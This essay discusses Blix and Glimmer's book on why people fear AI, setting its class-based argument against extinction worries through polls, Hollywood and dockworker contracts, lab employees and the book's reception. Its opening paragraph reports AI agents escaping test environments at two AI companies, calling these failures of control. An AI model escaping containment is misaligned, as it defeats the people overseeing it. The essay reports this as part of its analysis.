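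In 2026, after the book came out, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. That November, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. An agent that gets out of a test environment is far less dangerous than one that kills everyone, and the employees could be wrong. But the incidents were failures to control real systems, and a theory about the audience's feelings can't explain them away.

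### Where the two views fit together

Blix and Glimmer's account of the will to profit explains why companies might build dangerous AI better than it explains why people fear it. The head of an AI company who wants to spend another year testing a model is in much the same position as the head of ExxonMobil. Customers and investors may go to a rival that tests less, and the board may look for someone who will release the model sooner. Blix and Glimmer note that executives answer moral objections with "If we don't do it, someone else will."

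People who fear extinction make the same complaint. A protester who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development insists in Fortune (2026) that "Everyone else is doing it" is no excuse. Writers on AI safety also see races between developers as one of the main sources of catastrophic risk.

The views differ on what would remove the danger. If the fear is about capitalism, ending the race for profit should remove the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that would only delay it, because somebody would still have to find out how to give a machine the intended goals. Governments can also race each other for military reasons rather than for profit.

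### What surveys show about class

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll survey from September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. This could give Blix and Glimmer some support, since most respondents were more worried about the users than about the machine. But those users could be terrorists or hostile governments as easily as employers, and Blix and Glimmer would still have to explain why as many as a third of Americans are wrong about their own fear.

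Many Americans also say that they distrust AI companies. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. This shows that fears about capitalism and AI are widespread. But people who say openly that companies want to replace workers don't need to express this through a story about paperclips, so it is less necessary to read a hidden meaning into such stories.

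Richer people like AI better. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54 percent of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favorable view of it, compared with 43 percent of all voters. A year earlier, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60 percent of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm. We would expect this if the gains go to owners and the losses to workers. But both questions were about AI in general, not extinction.

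Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to whether people worry about extinction. YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, and 43 percent of those who had ever worked in the industry said they were, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. This is only a rough test of class, because people who have worked in it range from support staff to executives.

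Politics makes a much bigger difference. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2026 the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Liberals' economic position is unlikely to have changed that much in three years. They may have become more suspicious of the people who own AI, which would fit Blix and Glimmer's argument, or they may have paid more attention to the warnings.

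None of these numbers can settle the claim about class, because Blix and Glimmer say that classes differ in why they fear AI, and two groups can be equally afraid for different reasons. A better test would be to ask owners, professionals and warehouse workers how they imagine AI ending humanity, and compare their answers.

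## Organizing workers as the answer, and how the book was received

Blix and Glimmer want workers to gain collective power over how employers use AI. If the danger comes from who owns AI and the profit they have to make with it, better AI under the same owners would not remove the danger. On the book's web page, Blix and Glimmer look forward to technologies that "serve the people rather than capital." A short notice on the website Bubbles concludes more bluntly that only "organized, democratic control of labor" can stand up to capital.

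Many AI researchers would instead put their hopes in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Blix and Glimmer don't discuss alignment research by name in their introduction or first chapter, so the contrast with organizing is an inference from their argument. Amazon's cameras already do more or less what Amazon intends, and the workers object to those intentions. But a worker-owned laboratory would still have to find out how to make a powerful AI do what its workers want, so organizing can't replace alignment.

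### Bringing professionals into the labor movement

The detailed strategy comes from Blix alone, in the interview with Mak. Blix starts from what nineteenth-century socialists expected, which was that factories would push nearly all workers into similar jobs at similar wages, and that workers would then easily see themselves as one class. Instead, each round of deskilling also created some better-paid jobs, and most people came to think of themselves as middle class.

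Blix suggests that people are middle class if they earn extra because their work helps an employer pay someone else less. The engineer who programs the machinist's computer-controlled machine is in this position. Such people might object to capitalism on moral grounds, but they had no strong financial reason to.

In Blix's view, AI gives them one, because it now threatens both their pay and the quality of their work, which many of them care about a great deal. Many teachers took the job despite the salary, and a doctor with no interest in socialism still wants patients to get well. Organizers can therefore try to show such people that both threats come from the same search for profit. Blix thinks this is urgent, because middle-class people who become radical and don't join the left will join the right.

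Blix also suggested starting with organizations that professionals already belong to, such as the bar associations that help maintain standards among lawyers. If cheap AI work threatens both those standards and lawyers' pay, members might turn the association into something more like a union. Mak thought doctors' associations were already moving this way by raising concerns about debt and insecure work alongside the quality of care. Blix called the bar a "silly example" and left it to people in each profession to work out what would suit them.

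It is also an awkward example, because a bar association's members include the partners who own law firms as well as the junior lawyers they employ. And in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers broke antitrust law, so a bar can't simply bargain over pay as a union does. It is better placed to keep competitors out. Persuading a state to ban legal advice from AI would protect lawyers' incomes, but it would leave some people who can't afford a lawyer with no advice at all.

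Deskilling causes a more general problem for the strategy, because a strike works when the employer needs the strikers, and deskilling makes them easier to replace. Workers may therefore have the least power to organize when they have the most reason to. Organizing can still succeed, though. Most American car workers in the 1930s were easy to replace, yet workers at General Motors won union recognition by occupying its factories. But they could stop production because they had jobs, unlike the young people whom employers no longer hire for work that AI can do.

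### Why "just hype" is a poor slogan for a union

Blix thinks that calling AI "just hype" also confuses people about whom they are bargaining against, because it makes a boss who buys AI seem like a victim of a swindle, much like the employees who have to use it. But even a mediocre chatbot gives the company what it paid for if the boss can use it to talk employees into lower pay.

The organizer of a reading group that discussed the book drew the same lesson from Blix's interviews. *Why We Fear AI, a conversation with Hagen Blix (and stickers)* (AI Skeptics Reading Group, 2026) connects that lesson to managers who tell their staff to use AI or "get left behind," which the organizer takes to mean being laid off.

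Still, exaggerated claims about AI do mislead some bosses. A company that dismisses its translators and then loses its clients has misjudged the technology, and the translators can use that failure when they negotiate. So debunking such claims can help a union.

Blix also warns against waiting for the market to crash, because the trained models would still exist and whoever bought the bankrupt companies' data centers could keep running them. Online shopping survived the dot-com crash of 2000, even though many online shops were ruined. A crash would matter more to someone who fears superintelligence, since AI companies would find it much harder to pay for training larger models.

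### What the strikes won

In their introduction, Blix and Glimmer cite three unions that have fought over AI or automation. Two represent Hollywood's writers and actors, who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI. Blix and Glimmer write that under the writers' contract, AI "cannot be used to replace writers."

The contract is somewhat narrower than that. It lets studios use AI, but AI-generated text does not count as literary material, and a studio can't require a writer to use AI. So a studio can't have a machine write a first draft and then pay a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it. This protects writers from exactly the kind of offer that clients can make to translators.

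The actors won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent and pay fairly to simulate the actor's likeness, voice or performance with AI.

The third union represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, who struck for three days in October 2024 for higher pay and limits on automation. The strike ended with an agreement on pay, and the two sides reached one on automation the following January. The contract rules out fully automated terminals but lets employers introduce partly automated cranes if they also add jobs. Blix and Glimmer note that many people saw the strike as part of a wider resistance to AI, though it had more to do with cranes than with language models.

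The Hollywood unions have since bargained again, and members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, ratified a new contract in June 2026 without a strike. Union leaders say it protects actors against synthetic performers created by AI (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). More than 90 percent of the votes were in favor, compared with 78 percent in 2023, when many of the opponents thought the AI terms were too weak. But only about 19 percent of eligible members voted in 2026, so the result may show a lack of interest as much as satisfaction.

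The new contract runs for four years instead of the usual three. The studios asked for the extra year, and the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile for members, according to *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) in SAG-AFTRA's magazine. In April, the writers also agreed to a four-year contract. In October, actors ratified two television animation contracts of the same length (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

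AI can change a lot in four years. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before these votes. Unions usually give up the right to strike while a contract is in force, so the 2026 terms may have to cover systems that none of the negotiators could describe.

These are also unusually strong unions. A film studio can't easily replace famous actors, and dockworkers can stop much of a country's trade by striking. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The three cases show that workers can win limits on AI when they already have bargaining power, but Blix's strategy is meant for professionals who are about to lose theirs.

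### Could a union restrain a dangerous model?

None of these contracts applies inside an AI laboratory. The actors' union can stop a studio from copying a voice without permission, but it has no say in what OpenAI trains. If the danger is an AI that its makers can't control, the laboratory's own employees are the workers best placed to intervene.

Technology workers have sometimes changed what their companies do. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. Other companies took over the work, as executives predict when they say someone else will do it.

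Objecting without such numbers is riskier. Blix and Glimmer recall that Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell shortly after their paper on the dangers of language models became public. (Google has said that Gebru resigned.) A union might have protected them.

But employees who can act together won't necessarily choose caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and the board gave in within days. Many of the employees also held shares they hoped to sell soon, so their class position was mixed, like that of the well-paid engineer with a stock portfolio. They used their collective power to defeat the body that was supposed to oversee the company.

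Their successors may be more worried, since some employees reportedly doubt that their companies' strongest models can be safely released. If enough of them refused to work on a release, the company would have trouble going ahead. A rival could still release its own model, so restraint at one laboratory would need something that binds the others.

State laws do bind several companies at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Publishing a framework doesn't make a model safe, but the whistleblower protection gives employees some of the security a union would.

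An agreement among laboratories could address the race more directly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Blix and Glimmer's account of competition suggests that laboratories would abandon a voluntary agreement once keeping it became expensive enough.

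Governments could enforce such limits, and a strong labor movement could press them to do so. Organizing seems more likely to reduce the risk of extinction this way than by bargaining over AI workplace by workplace. But the movement would then have to demand limits on what AI companies build, as well as on how employers use AI.

### Reviews, endorsements and readers

Few people have reviewed the book at length, and no AI safety researcher seems to have published a reply to it. Its web page carries praise from Shannon Vallor, Nick Couldry and Jathan Sadowski, who have all written critical books about technology. Such endorsements help sell a book, so they are weak evidence about its argument. Sadowski also co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, a podcast that has interviewed Blix.

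The most detailed review is by Villarreal, who thinks the book is probably as good as this kind of left-wing theory gets. Villarreal writes that Blix and Glimmer understand the technology and so avoid basic mistakes that other such books make, but that they treat AI too much as a direct continuation of enclosure and Taylorism and show little curiosity about how it might differ from the past. Villarreal still recommends the book to readers who want to learn about AI's dystopian uses or what the left currently thinks of AI.

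Villarreal also wants the left to imagine a good future with AI. This matters for organizing because a union has to know what to ask for as well as what to refuse. The writers' contract, for example, lets a writer choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum reviewed the book in the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry*. His review is the only one listed on the book's web page.

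Mandy Brown wrote two sympathetic reading notes for A Working Library. Brown points out that deskilling can hurt people whose own work hasn't changed. A copywriter may still write every sentence, but will come under pressure to write more for less money if many other people can now do the job.

In the second note, on A Working Library, Brown argues that people who tell workers to learn AI or be left behind are admitting that many will be left behind, and that those who keep up will only face another round. Brown sees little reason to stay on that path and adds that "there are a whole lot of us back here." The notice on Bubbles has the same one-sentence summary of the book as Brown's site, so it is probably Brown's too and shouldn't count as a separate opinion.

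On Goodreads, 30 of the 39 ratings for Blix and Glimmer's book are four or five stars, but only ten readers wrote reviews. Jim Loter found the historical and economic arguments worth engaging with but the second part chaotic. Another reader said the book lacked an analysis of race, which seemed a strange omission given that it criticizes eugenics and policing.

The sharpest comment on the book's politics comes from an anonymous reader, who found that its only concrete recommendation was to build labor power. This reader suspects that if Blix and Glimmer had been more specific, they would have ended up agreeing that AI needs heavy regulation or a halt to research, as people who fear extinction believe. That seems quite possible. Blix explains how to recruit people but says much less about what they should demand once they join.

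The book has reached more people through interviews than through reviews. Blix discussed it for about an hour in Liberal Currents' *Half the Answer #11* (2025), and Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, published an interview with Blix. Blix says a 2026 book by Cory Doctorow opens with Doctorow hearing Blix on *This Machine Kills*.

Some readers have also tried to put the argument to use. According to its schedule in *Why We Fear AI (chapter 5 + conclusion)* (2026), the AI Skeptics Reading Group read the book over six weeks from March 2026. It then invited Blix to talk about the book and about organizing. In an email before the conversation, the group's organizer asked how Blix's ideas could help "recruit comrades in this new luddite movement." The organizer also announced stickers with slogans such as "Destroy AI" to support a campaign against a data center in the Ypsilanti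 and Ann Arbor area of Michigan.

The original Luddites often broke machines to put pressure on their employers over wages. Eric Hobsbawm, the historian whom Blix and Glimmer quote at the start of their introduction, called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot." This history makes "Destroy AI" a less odd slogan to take from a book that blames capitalism rather than machines. A campaign against a data center also puts pressure on AI companies more directly than an actors' contract can, because the companies need somewhere to train and run their models.
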